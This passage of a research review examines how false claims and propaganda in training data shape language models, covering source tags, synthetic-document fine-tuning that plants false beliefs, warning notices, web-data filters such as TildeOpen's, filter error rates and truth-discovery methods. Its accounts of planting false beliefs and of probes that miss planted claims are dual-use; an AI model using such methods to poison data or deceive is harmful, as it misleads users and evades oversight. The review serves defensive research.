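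Some of the stage 2 definitions had a tag the model had never seen. When asked directly who the people in these definitions were, the model did better than it did for people whose definitions had the reliable tag. This order reversed when Krasheninnikov and colleagues merged the two stages into one, and they aren't sure why the original result differed. If the original result held in general, a model would learn to discount a bad source but not to prefer a good source to an unknown one, and a propagandist could escape a bad reputation by registering a new domain name.

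A usually reliable source could also mislead the model somewhat. In one variation, definitions with the reliable tag were correct for 95% of the people defined, and those with the unreliable tag were wrong for 95%. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones.

It isn't clear how the model learned any of this. Each training example moves the model's parameters in a particular direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after stage 1, a definition with the reliable tag moved the parameters in a direction more similar to the one for questions about the same person, so learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions. They couldn't establish what caused this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a more abstract explanation, in which the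 model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain other text in the training data.

The bigger problem is that "reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could therefore support each other. Text from a newspaper that prints a Chinese government script helps predict the many web pages that copied the script, so a model that learns to trust whatever helps it predict other text could learn to trust that newspaper.

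### A test with a larger model

A later experiment on a much larger model found little sign that reputable names made it more likely to accept a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents written by another AI system, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every AI-written document assumed the same false claim was true, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

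They then rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce adoption on some measures, but it also made many documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not have been the cause.

Unlike in the Cleopatra experiment, Slocum and colleagues didn't first teach the model which institutions were reliable. The model had to rely on whatever it had learned about them in pretraining, as a commercial model would. But when 40,000 documents all agree, a famous name may add little, and the result could be different for a claim that appears in only a few places. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models do respond to source names while answering, though repeating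 a claim from a less credible source can outweigh this effect.

### Labelling pages with their web address

Every web page's address is already a kind of source tag, but developers usually discard it before training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each page for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

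A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Ordinary training on the same amount of text gave 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. On one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, the labelled model scored 38.5% and the ordinary one 35.2%. But the ordinary model scored 37.8% with 240 billion tokens, so most of this gain could come from more efficient learning in general, not from a particular resistance to falsehood. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

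Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with other labels on a model of about the same size. With addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. After 100 billion tokens, the difference in average score was small, at 47.8% with addresses and 46.7% without. The gain appeared only when each test prompt included five worked examples; with none, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%.

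Labelling each page with a quality score didn't help. The model averaged 46.6% with five examples and 45.8% with none, and adding the scores alongside page addresses removed the gain that addresses gave on their own. This is disappointing because a quality score is the closest of these labels to an instruction about which pages to trust. However, the scores came from a classifier that rated how educational a page was, not how accurate. Fan and colleagues also used the FineWeb-Edu corpus, which already leaves out pages with low scores, so the scores varied less.

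Fan and colleagues tried the exact method that Gao and colleagues used and found no average gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, models or testing software could explain this.

### Trust or grouping?

To test whether the model was using information it had learned about sites like Wikipedia, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7%. They conclude that labels help mainly by indicating which documents belong together. The model may then learn to prioritise useful groups, or it may just organise the text better without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

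We can't tell from the random strings which of these is right, because the tags in the Cleopatra experiment were also random strings and the model still learned which was reliable. Labels that described a page's topic, such as "technology leader biography", are stronger evidence that grouping is enough. They gave an average of 56.6%, even though a topic isn't a source whose reliability the model could learn. This evidence isn't conclusive either, since another of the labels, "gaming forum", indicates something about a page's reliability as well as its subject.

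Labels give a developer some control over which documents a model imitates when it answers. On a test of common sense, the model that Gao and colleagues trained with labels scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. But factquizmaster.com, an address they had invented, also improved the model's score, so a respectable-sounding name alone can change its answers.

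### When labels do harm

A model that gets used to labels may do worse without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from 32 possible grammars, each made by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. For some models, half of the training strings had labels that revealed the rules used at some or all of the levels.

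Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically:

| Symbols given | Trained without labels | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

When given only five symbols, the models trained with three or five levels of labels almost always failed. Further tests of their internal activations suggested that they were worse at inferring the grammar from a short text because the labels had identified it for them during training. With more text, they caught up with the models trained without labels, and those trained with three levels did slightly better. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that labels on English web pages helped only when the prompts were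 longer.

Questions to a chatbot are often short and have no source label. A model that had relied on labels to tell propaganda from reporting might be worse at telling them apart in such questions. The 0.0% figure is not a forecast for a commercial model, though, because these grammars are far simpler than human language and the models were small. Mixing in unlabelled text also seems to work much better with real web pages. When Gao and colleagues labelled every page throughout training, the average fell to 50.3%, but with 10% of pages unlabelled it was 56.4%.

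### Notices that a document is false

If a developer knows that a document is false, it could tell the model so. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document in their training set, stating that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models "believe something false". The false claims ranged from egregious ones, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square), to plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 (he joined it).

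The notice weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A longer notice explaining exactly what was false produced the same pattern, as did one labeling the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". Yet when Slocum and colleagues showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the notice and classified the documents as false.

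The way training works may explain this. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and the notice was only one sentence. To predict the rest of the document, the model had to make the false claim more probable, and nothing in the data penalised it for also making the claim when there was no notice.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem in a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters. One invented claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the training documents included repeated warnings that it was false. Across a set of such claims, *Negation Neglect* reports that the model's average rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training. Most people would find the Sheeran story absurd, so a developer can't assume that warnings will protect a model from every implausible claim.

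Some notices may work better than others. The LessWrong user gabeorosan reports informal experiments in which a plain denial had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who called it false, reduced the model's belief significantly more. The poster had expected this because such framings are closer to what a model has already seen in training. This result would be worth testing properly, since a developer could write such notices as easily as any other.

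### The exception for pretending

One method did prevent the model from adopting even plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on synthetic conversations instead of documents. They began each conversation with a system message that listed the false claims, labeled them as false, and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed this message, the model no longer treated the claims as true.

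Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This may be because an instruction to pretend explains the false answers that follow, so the model can learn to give them only when it has that instruction. A notice that only labels a document false doesn't explain why the document still makes the claim.

The format mattered too. When Slocum and colleagues put a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents, the model's belief in the false claims fell, but it still absorbed some of them. Most pretraining text consists of documents, so to apply this method to a web corpus, a developer would have to identify the false pages and then turn them into conversations.

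### How deeply does a model hold a planted claim?

A model might repeat a false claim without relying on it for anything else. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resembled those for true claims.

Claims that the model had learned from documents usually passed the first two tests, except for some of the most egregious ones. In the cake example, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, which requires a temperature that the question doesn't mention. Telling the model that its recent training had contained something false, and that it should answer from common sense, reduced its belief only slightly. It also held its position through four rounds of debate with another AI system, and often argued back. The documents were all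 in English, but the model also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

By contrast, a model that had only read the false claim in its prompt often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting with training, using documents that assumed a fact and attaching each one to a block in the prompt that stated the fact. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but still gave way under repeated challenge. The comparison models held their beliefs better, perhaps because tying a claim to a label makes a model hold it less firmly. But they had also trained on 10,000 documents for each fact instead of 200 to 500, which might explain the difference.

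For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. These usually marked the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, classifiers trained partly on other planted claims caught most of the falsehoods but missed many of the plausible ones, including three of the five about recent events. A developer using this method to find planted claims would therefore miss many of the ones users are most likely to believe.

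Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of a single text were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but varied documents did much more to change its reasoning about related subjects. If this also applies to propaganda, reprinting one script may be enough to change what a chatbot says about an event, but a campaign that also produces textbooks, interviews and commentary would do more to change how it reasons about related subjects.

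It is debatable whether "belief" is the right word. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models trained this way may be playing a role, or may hold a claim only in some contexts.

A model that retains some knowledge of the truth isn't necessarily safer. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured how strongly a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still favoured the true version of a fact after learning to assert a false one. The more it favoured the true version, the more misaligned it was, meaning its behaviour departed further from what a developer would want. This is only a correlation across different facts, but it gives reason to be wary of a notice that leaves a model asserting a claim it still represents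 as false.

### Labels in place of removal

A developer who knows that a document's main claim is false should leave the document out, because adding a notice that the claim is false may do almost nothing. Slocum and colleagues tested notices on a model that had already finished its training, and the false documents made up half of the new data. Notices might work better in full pretraining, where a model also reads text that contradicts the claim, but a developer who removes the document doesn't have to rely on that hope.

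Labels suit documents that mix truth with falsehood better than removal does. Removing a scripted newspaper article loses its accurate details as well as its slant. Labelling it with the newspaper's name might let the model learn the slanted account as something that this newspaper prints. The experiments with web addresses measured general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether labelling keeps a source's false claims out of unlabelled answers.

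A label also has to name the right source. Most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state news came from other kinds of site, so a model could not tell from their web addresses that they matched state news.

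## How well can misinformation be filtered out of training data?

Training corpora contain billions of pages, too many for any staff to read, so developers must rely on automated filters to find false documents. But most current filters are designed to remove spam, gibberish and pornography.

### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a crawler saves two versions of a 600-word introduction to genetics. They are identical except that one says human cells contain 48 chromosomes and the other gives the correct number, 46. A filter that measured truth would treat the two pages differently.

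The steps below come from two documented pipelines. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they prepared text for a model of 34 European languages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of Common Crawl remains after the filters of DCLM, an open project on training data.

The TildeOpen pipeline first filters pages by their address. It drops pages from blacklisted sites, from sites with pornographic keywords in their names, and from addresses with more than four subdomains, which usually contain spam. Both genetics pages come from a site that isn't blacklisted, so both stay.

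The next step is to remove duplicates. A program called Onion breaks each paragraph into five-word sequences and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of them have already appeared in the data. If more than half of a page's paragraphs are duplicates, the whole page counts as a duplicate. Our two pages are almost identical, so only the one Onion processes first will remain, which could be the one with the wrong number.

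Removing duplicates helps with reprints, since it reduces fifty copies of the wine producers' press release to roughly one. But a campaign can have a language model reword every copy. Bergmanis and colleagues also had too much English text to deduplicate with Onion, so they relied on any duplicate removal its suppliers had done.

The next filtering rules concern the surface of the text. TildeOpen's developers discard a page if it has fewer than 50 words, if digits make up more than 11% of its characters, or if punctuation makes up less than 1.2% or more than 8%. The two genetics pages have the same figures on all of these measures, because 48 and 46 both have two digits.

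DCLM uses similar rules and a language detector. This is how much of Common Crawl each filter left, measured in tokens:

| Filter | What it measures | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Resemblance to English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| All the surface rules together | The above and similar features | 13% |
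| Surface rules, duplicate removal and a quality classifier | Also resemblance to chosen examples of good text | 2.1% |

The quality classifier is the filtering step that is easiest to mistake for a test of truth. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), DCLM's classifier learned to distinguish instruction data, text that teaches chatbots to answer requests, from ordinary web pages. It therefore favours pages that read like a chatbot's answers or an exam. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of French and English models, reports an experiment in which questions from two standard tests were hidden in a large corpus. DCLM's classifier ranked all of them in the top 5%.

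Another popular classifier, FineWeb-Edu, rates how educational a page is. A large language model scored sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to imitate its scores. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu would have rejected now passed (the paper's abstract puts the share of reversed decisions at 7%). The rewriting may have altered some of the content, and some of the new versions may have been clearer, but clearer presentation doesn't make a page's claims more accurate.

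The scoring model may also rate pages too highly. Human raters following the same instructions scored 100 of these pages 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

Advertising also gets through filters. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes how adverts and text written to rank well in search engines survived the first two phases of filtering. DFRLab got Meta's Llama 3.1 to output phone numbers from public relations firms' announcements, so those announcements had evidently passed Meta's checks.

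A developer can also ask a language model to rate accuracy directly. *Gaperon* describes a classifier trained on ratings that covered accuracy along with clarity, grammar and other qualities. Such a rater could well mark down a page that gives the human chromosome count as 48, because current models have learned that it is 46, but a rater trained on the textbooks of 1940 would have marked down the correct page instead. The rating depends on what the model has already learned, so this method works best on old, settled questions and worst on recent news.

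### What a filter's error rates mean

Suppose that a developer nevertheless builds a filter for propaganda, and that it catches 90% of propaganda while wrongly flagging 5% of everything else. In a corpus of a million documents, 1% of them propaganda, it would do this:

| | Propaganda | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Left | 1,000 | 940,500 |

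Only 9,000 of the 58,500 removed documents, about 15%, were propaganda. A flag is quite strong evidence, since the filter is 18 times as likely to flag a propaganda document as any other document (0.90 / 0.05). But the prior odds that a document is propaganda are 1 to 99, so the odds for a flagged document are only 18 to 99. The filter still achieves its main purpose, reducing propaganda from 1% of the corpus to about 0.11%.

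Both figures depend heavily on how common the propaganda is. The Pravda network's English pages made up at most about one page in 50,000 of a crawl. At that rate, the same filter would remove 18 Pravda pages per million, along with about 50,000 other pages. Waight and colleagues, however, found that up to 24% of Chinese documents with certain political keywords matched state-coordinated news. If 24% of the documents are propaganda, 85% of those the filter removes are propaganda, although so are 3.2% of those it keeps. A developer therefore loses much less good text by applying such a filter only to the subjects that propagandists write about.

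Losing 5% of the good documents may not matter much in English, where DCLM's filters discard about 98% of the text anyway. It matters more in Latvian, because there is much less text to start with. TildeOpen's developers had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian, compared with 397.4 billion of English, and repeated the Latvian text more than twice on average to make up for the shortage.

The wrongly flagged 5% will be the documents most like propaganda, such as news reports on the same war, histories of it, and fact-checks that quote the false story. There may not be many such documents, even in English.

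For any particular question, what matters is the balance of the documents that bear on it. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simplified model that answers a question by taking a weighted vote of similar training examples. In this model, filtering helps only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the right ones. If p is the share of relevant documents with the right answer, and the filter keeps a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the others, the new share is

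p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In the corpus where only 10% of documents give the right number of human chromosomes, 46, a filter that keeps 95% of the right documents and 10% of the wrong ones raises that share to 51%. A quality filter could lower the share instead if the false number, 48, appears mostly in polished textbooks. If the filter keeps 4% of the pages that give 48 but only 2% of those that give 46, the share falls from 10% to 5%.

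### How TildeOpen filtered Russian propaganda

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde released in September 2025. Bergmanis and colleagues filtered its training data for state propaganda in two steps, and they believe nobody had filtered a language model's training data this way before.

Bergmanis and colleagues first applied a blocklist of sites in every language. It included Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. They call this step a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. The sanctions they cite ban broadcasting and distributing the state outlets' content, but it isn't obvious that training a model counts as either.

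A blocklist also misses copies on other sites, where most of the matches with Chinese state news appeared. *Re: Russia* warns that removing sites marked as Pravda isn't enough, because the network's material also gets into Wikipedia.

Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text after this step, so they also filtered by topic. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They then removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

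The method detects a document's topic but not which side it takes. For example, Meduza, an independent news site run by Russian journalists in Riga, reports in Russian on the shelling of Ukrainian cities. Its articles share much of their vocabulary with Kremlin accounts of the same events, so the filter would probably remove both.

Bergmanis and colleagues had a good reason for accepting such losses. Most Russian-language web pages come from Russia, where publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison and a December 2022 law effectively criminalises dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. People there would publish articles supporting the war whether or not the claims in them were true, so such an article is almost no evidence that its claims are true. Leaving the text in would not have given the model a balanced sample of Russian opinion either. They argue that writers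 in other languages can and do disagree about these subjects, so they filtered those languages only by site.

The model then has to learn about the war mainly from text in other languages, and it may not apply that knowledge to questions in Russian. The filter also removed the harmless history. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums where Russians discuss public affairs.

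They report no measurement of whether any of this worked. They couldn't afford to train a second model without the filter, and they ran no formal safety or bias evaluation. They say the model's output may still reflect Russian propaganda. They also don't give the share of the removed documents that were propaganda, so neither of the filter's error rates is known. Tilde (2025) nonetheless advertised the model's "safeguards against Russian disinformation" in a press release.

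Comparing two much smaller models, one trained with the filter and one without, would give a first indication of the filter's effect. The test questions could come from an Estonian benchmark that covers 14 propaganda narratives in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*

The drawbacks of filtering are clearer than its benefits. In The Recursive's *AI Shouldn’t Be English-Centric*, Tilde says it had to discard a large amount of text in small languages, partly to remove Russian propaganda and partly to keep subjects such as EU legislation from dominating the data.

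### Whose text do filters remove?

A filter that removes documents by subject will also remove text by the people the subject concerns. For example, filtering out Russian documents about LGBT subjects removes state-approved abuse, but also whatever gay Russians managed to publish about their own lives.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked for this effect in four filters that developers use against offensive text: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and picked out sentences that mention a gender or a part of the world.

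The list of sexual words produced the largest differences. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people, and 61.4% of those that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, while the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus flagged only 8.1% of them. The list of slurs flagged sentences that mention transgender people slightly less often than those that mention cisgender people (3.5% compared with 5.7%).

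Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages show which filter flagged a sentence, not how likely a sentence about a transgender person is to be removed from a corpus. Suppose there were 1,000 sentences about each group and the filters flagged 100 in each set. The list of sexual words could account for 77 of the flags in one group and 49 in the other, even though both groups lost the same amount of text. The audit is good evidence that the word list affects the groups differently, but weaker evidence about how much text about each group is removed overall.

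Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the students would probably have agreed with the filters more often on ordinary text. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

None of the four filters targets false claims, so these rates don't measure how often a misinformation filter would make mistakes. But the mistakes would have the same cause. A word list flags a word whether the writer is using it as an insult, quoting it or complaining about it. Similarly, a filter that flags "bioweapons" and "Ukraine" will remove the false story, the news report about it, and the correction.

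The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political views. One was a claim that the Democrats were letting in huge numbers of foreigners under the guise of asylum to win votes. None of the four filters flagged it, but three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content) did. The two students' reasons for keeping it were unrelated to its accuracy. A misinformation filter would have to classify such a sentence as either a false claim or an opinion.

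### Do large models still need filtered data?

Mohri and colleagues question whether developers should filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, using the filters in the table of remaining text. They trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, with many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text.

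Filtering helped when computing power was limited. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, though the smallest model looked unlikely ever to do so. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can learn from bad text without it interfering with what the model learns from good text.

In one test, they also deliberately added extra web pages with the words of each shuffled, using up to eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. The larger models usually performed better with the shuffled text than without it. Shuffling the words of "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" near "Paris", which a model can learn from.

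To test whether this matters in practice, they repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, then extrapolated. They predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's copy of Common Crawl would overtake training on a version filtered only by the surface rules at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest recent training runs, around 5 × 10²⁶. The prediction is a long extrapolation from small experiments, and until someone has that much computing power, the same results favour filtering.

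Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their finding doesn't extend to false claims. They expect a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. A model can distinguish shuffled text from ordinary writing, and shuffled text doesn't give a wrong answer to any question, whereas a well-written falsehood does. Their main measure wouldn't detect the damage, because it scores a model on how well it predicts other people's text, including their mistakes.

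They argue instead that harmful falsehoods are rare in Common Crawl. They searched it for documents on questions from a standard exam for language models, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer:

| Subject | Supporting documents per question | Contradicting documents per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |
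| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |

This is reassuring about exam subjects, but hardly anyone gains by spreading false answers to astronomy questions. Governments do spend a lot of money on false stories about wars and elections. Those stories also tend to be consistent, and Krestnikov's small models mostly failed to favor the truth over consistent errors. Accuracy about astronomy is therefore no evidence that a model trained on unfiltered data will be accurate about Ukraine.

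### Can a model rebut a falsehood it has never read?

Some researchers also object that removing every trace of a false story from the training data could leave a model unable to rebut it. A person who has never heard a conspiracy theory may be easier to convince than one who has heard it along with the reasons it is wrong, and models may be similar.

The best-known version of this argument for models is a proposal to "immunise" them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,611 false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. They mixed these with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. The models then rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that weren't in the training set, up from 45.8% before fine-tuning.

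This does not contradict the experiments in which a notice that a document was false had almost no effect, because those models were trained to predict the false document itself. Immunisation instead rewards the model for producing the correction and penalises it for endorsing the claim, which is much closer to what a developer wants it to do for users.

The protection extended only partly to new subjects. A model that trained on health claims alone rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, but only 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. At a larger dose, with false claims making up 20% of the training mix, one model rejected 85.0% of the test claims, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.4% to 55.2%.

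The main results omit how often the models rejected *true* claims, which matters because a model that called everything false would reject 100% of the false ones. Raza and colleagues say that immunisation may make models too quick to refuse, and leave the question to later work. This risk is greater because they want models to learn how misinformation sounds, including phrases such as "It has been reported that", which honest journalists also use. False claims can lack suspicious phrases, as Painter's count of 48 chromosomes did.

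All four models had already been trained on web text, which may well have included many of the 200 test claims, so the experiment also doesn't test a model that has never been trained on falsehoods. It does suggest that training on corrections can help after pretraining, whatever the pretraining data contained.

The closest evidence about pretraining itself concerns toxic text. In a 2025 paper cited by Mohri and colleagues, Kenneth Li and others argue that training a model on some toxic text makes it represent toxicity more clearly, which lets developers remove toxic behaviour more easily later. This may not carry over to false claims, because toxic language is usually visible in the words themselves, while our two genetics pages differ by one digit.

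Whether a model needs to have read a falsehood also depends on the falsehood. A model can reject the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes if it knows that they have 46. The story about American bioweapons in Ukraine is harder because the United States did fund public health laboratories there. A model that didn't know this might deny the true part of the story along with the false part, or be unable to explain where the story came from. It could learn what it needs from accurate reporting, without reading the propaganda.

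Fact-checks are especially valuable because they contain the claim, the true background and the reasons the claim is wrong. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that the Pravda network published an average of about 18,000 articles for each of its false claims. NewsGuard's product replaced those articles with a rebuttal in the material the models could use, and the models could then explain why the claims were false. NewsGuard sells this product, which works while a model is answering, not during training. A developer could make the same substitution in a training corpus if its filter can tell a fact-check from the story it corrects, which TildeOpen's topic clusters could not do.

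## Can a model be trained on verified text alone?

A verified corpus includes only text whose source or claims someone has checked, whereas a filter removes only text that looks wrong. To build a verified corpus, a developer could check who published a text, check each claim in it, or have a language model correct the whole corpus before training. Each method would keep out some falsehoods but miss others.

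### Trusting the publisher

Checking publishers takes the least work, because one decision can admit a million pages. Wikipedia's editors do something similar when they decide what an article may cite. The site's verifiability policy requires all material to be attributable to a reliable published source, and editors must cite that source for any claim that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. This applies however sure an editor is that the claim is true. An earlier version of the policy called this standard "verifiability, not truth".

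Under Wikipedia's policy, a reliable source is independent and has a reputation for checking facts, but whether a source is suitable also depends on the claim. The policy doesn't accept newspapers as reliable sources for medical claims, and it requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims. One warning sign of an exceptional claim is a report that someone said something out of character or against an interest they used to defend. Loi would give such testimony extra credit if it is genuine, but Wikipedia's editors must first consider carefully whether it is genuine. Editors also may not cite Wikipedia itself or websites that copy it, so that a claim can't be used as evidence for itself.

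Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a list that rates sources from "generally reliable" to "deprecated" (hardly ever to be cited). They agree on the ratings in public discussions, and a rating can depend on the topic or the date. The technology site CNET is rated reliable until October 2020 and unreliable from November 2022, when it began using AI to write articles that contained many errors. The editors reached no consensus on the two years in between. Rating sources takes a lot of volunteer time. The discussions about Fox News alone have run to hundreds of thousands of words.

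A developer could use such a list to choose training data, but it would work less well than it does for Wikipedia. An editor picks one article to support one claim, while a developer who includes a whole newspaper also gets its horoscopes, opinion columns and the stories it later retracted. The ratings also differ between Wikipedia's language editions. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while the English one has deprecated several Iranian state outlets.

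Mistakes that reputable publishers share, such as the old textbooks' 48 chromosomes, would get through too.

### How much text would be left?

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe *Common Corpus* as the largest open dataset for pretraining that avoids copyright problems. It has about 2 trillion tokens, including a large amount of computer code. DCLM's copy of Common Crawl has 240 trillion tokens, but DCLM's filters would keep only about 5 trillion of those, so a curated corpus can be nearly half as big as a heavily filtered web corpus. Two small models that Langlais and colleagues trained on *Common Corpus* performed about as well as other models of their size.

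However, they selected text by its copyright status, not its accuracy. Painter's 1923 paper is out of copyright in the United States, but most current genetics textbooks aren't, so a copyright rule can favour his incorrect chromosome count. Limiting the corpus to free text that has also been checked for accuracy would make it smaller, unless the developer paid publishers for more.

People couldn't do all the checking. Two trillion tokens are roughly 1.5 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take 100 million hours, or a year's work for 50,000 people. Checking the claims would take far longer. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

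### Working out who is right

Software can check claims more cheaply by comparing what different sources say. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews truth discovery methods, which combine conflicting information by estimating how reliable each source is. These methods need to know which facts are true to judge the sources, but they also need to know which sources are reliable to judge the facts. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) deals with this by repeatedly estimating one and then the other.

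Their example concerns the employers of five computer scientists (MSR is Microsoft Research):

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

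Source 1 is right about everyone, but suppose we don't know this and have only the first three sources. A majority vote gives the right employer for four of the researchers but ties on Carey. Source 1 agrees with the majority on all four, source 2 on three and source 3 on two, which is a reason to believe source 1 about Carey.

To turn this into probabilities, let A be a source's accuracy and n the number of possible wrong answers. The source gives an answer with probability A if that answer is right, and with probability (1 − A)/n if a different one is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore

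A ÷ ((1 − A)/n) = nA / (1 − A)

We score an answer by multiplying the ratios of all the sources that give it. An answer that no source gives scores 1. We divide each answer's score by the total for all possible answers to get the answer's probability. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers. We then repeat the calculation with the new accuracies.

Suppose n is 5 and we first assume every source is 80% accurate. Each ratio is then 20, and UC Irvine gets a probability of 20/63, or 32%, the same as AT&T and BEA. But the estimated accuracies are now 83% for source 1, 65% for source 2 and 47% for source 3. With these figures, the probability of UC Irvine rises to 59%, and in the next round to 70%, so the method has found the best source without anyone identifying it beforehand.

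### How copying breaks the method

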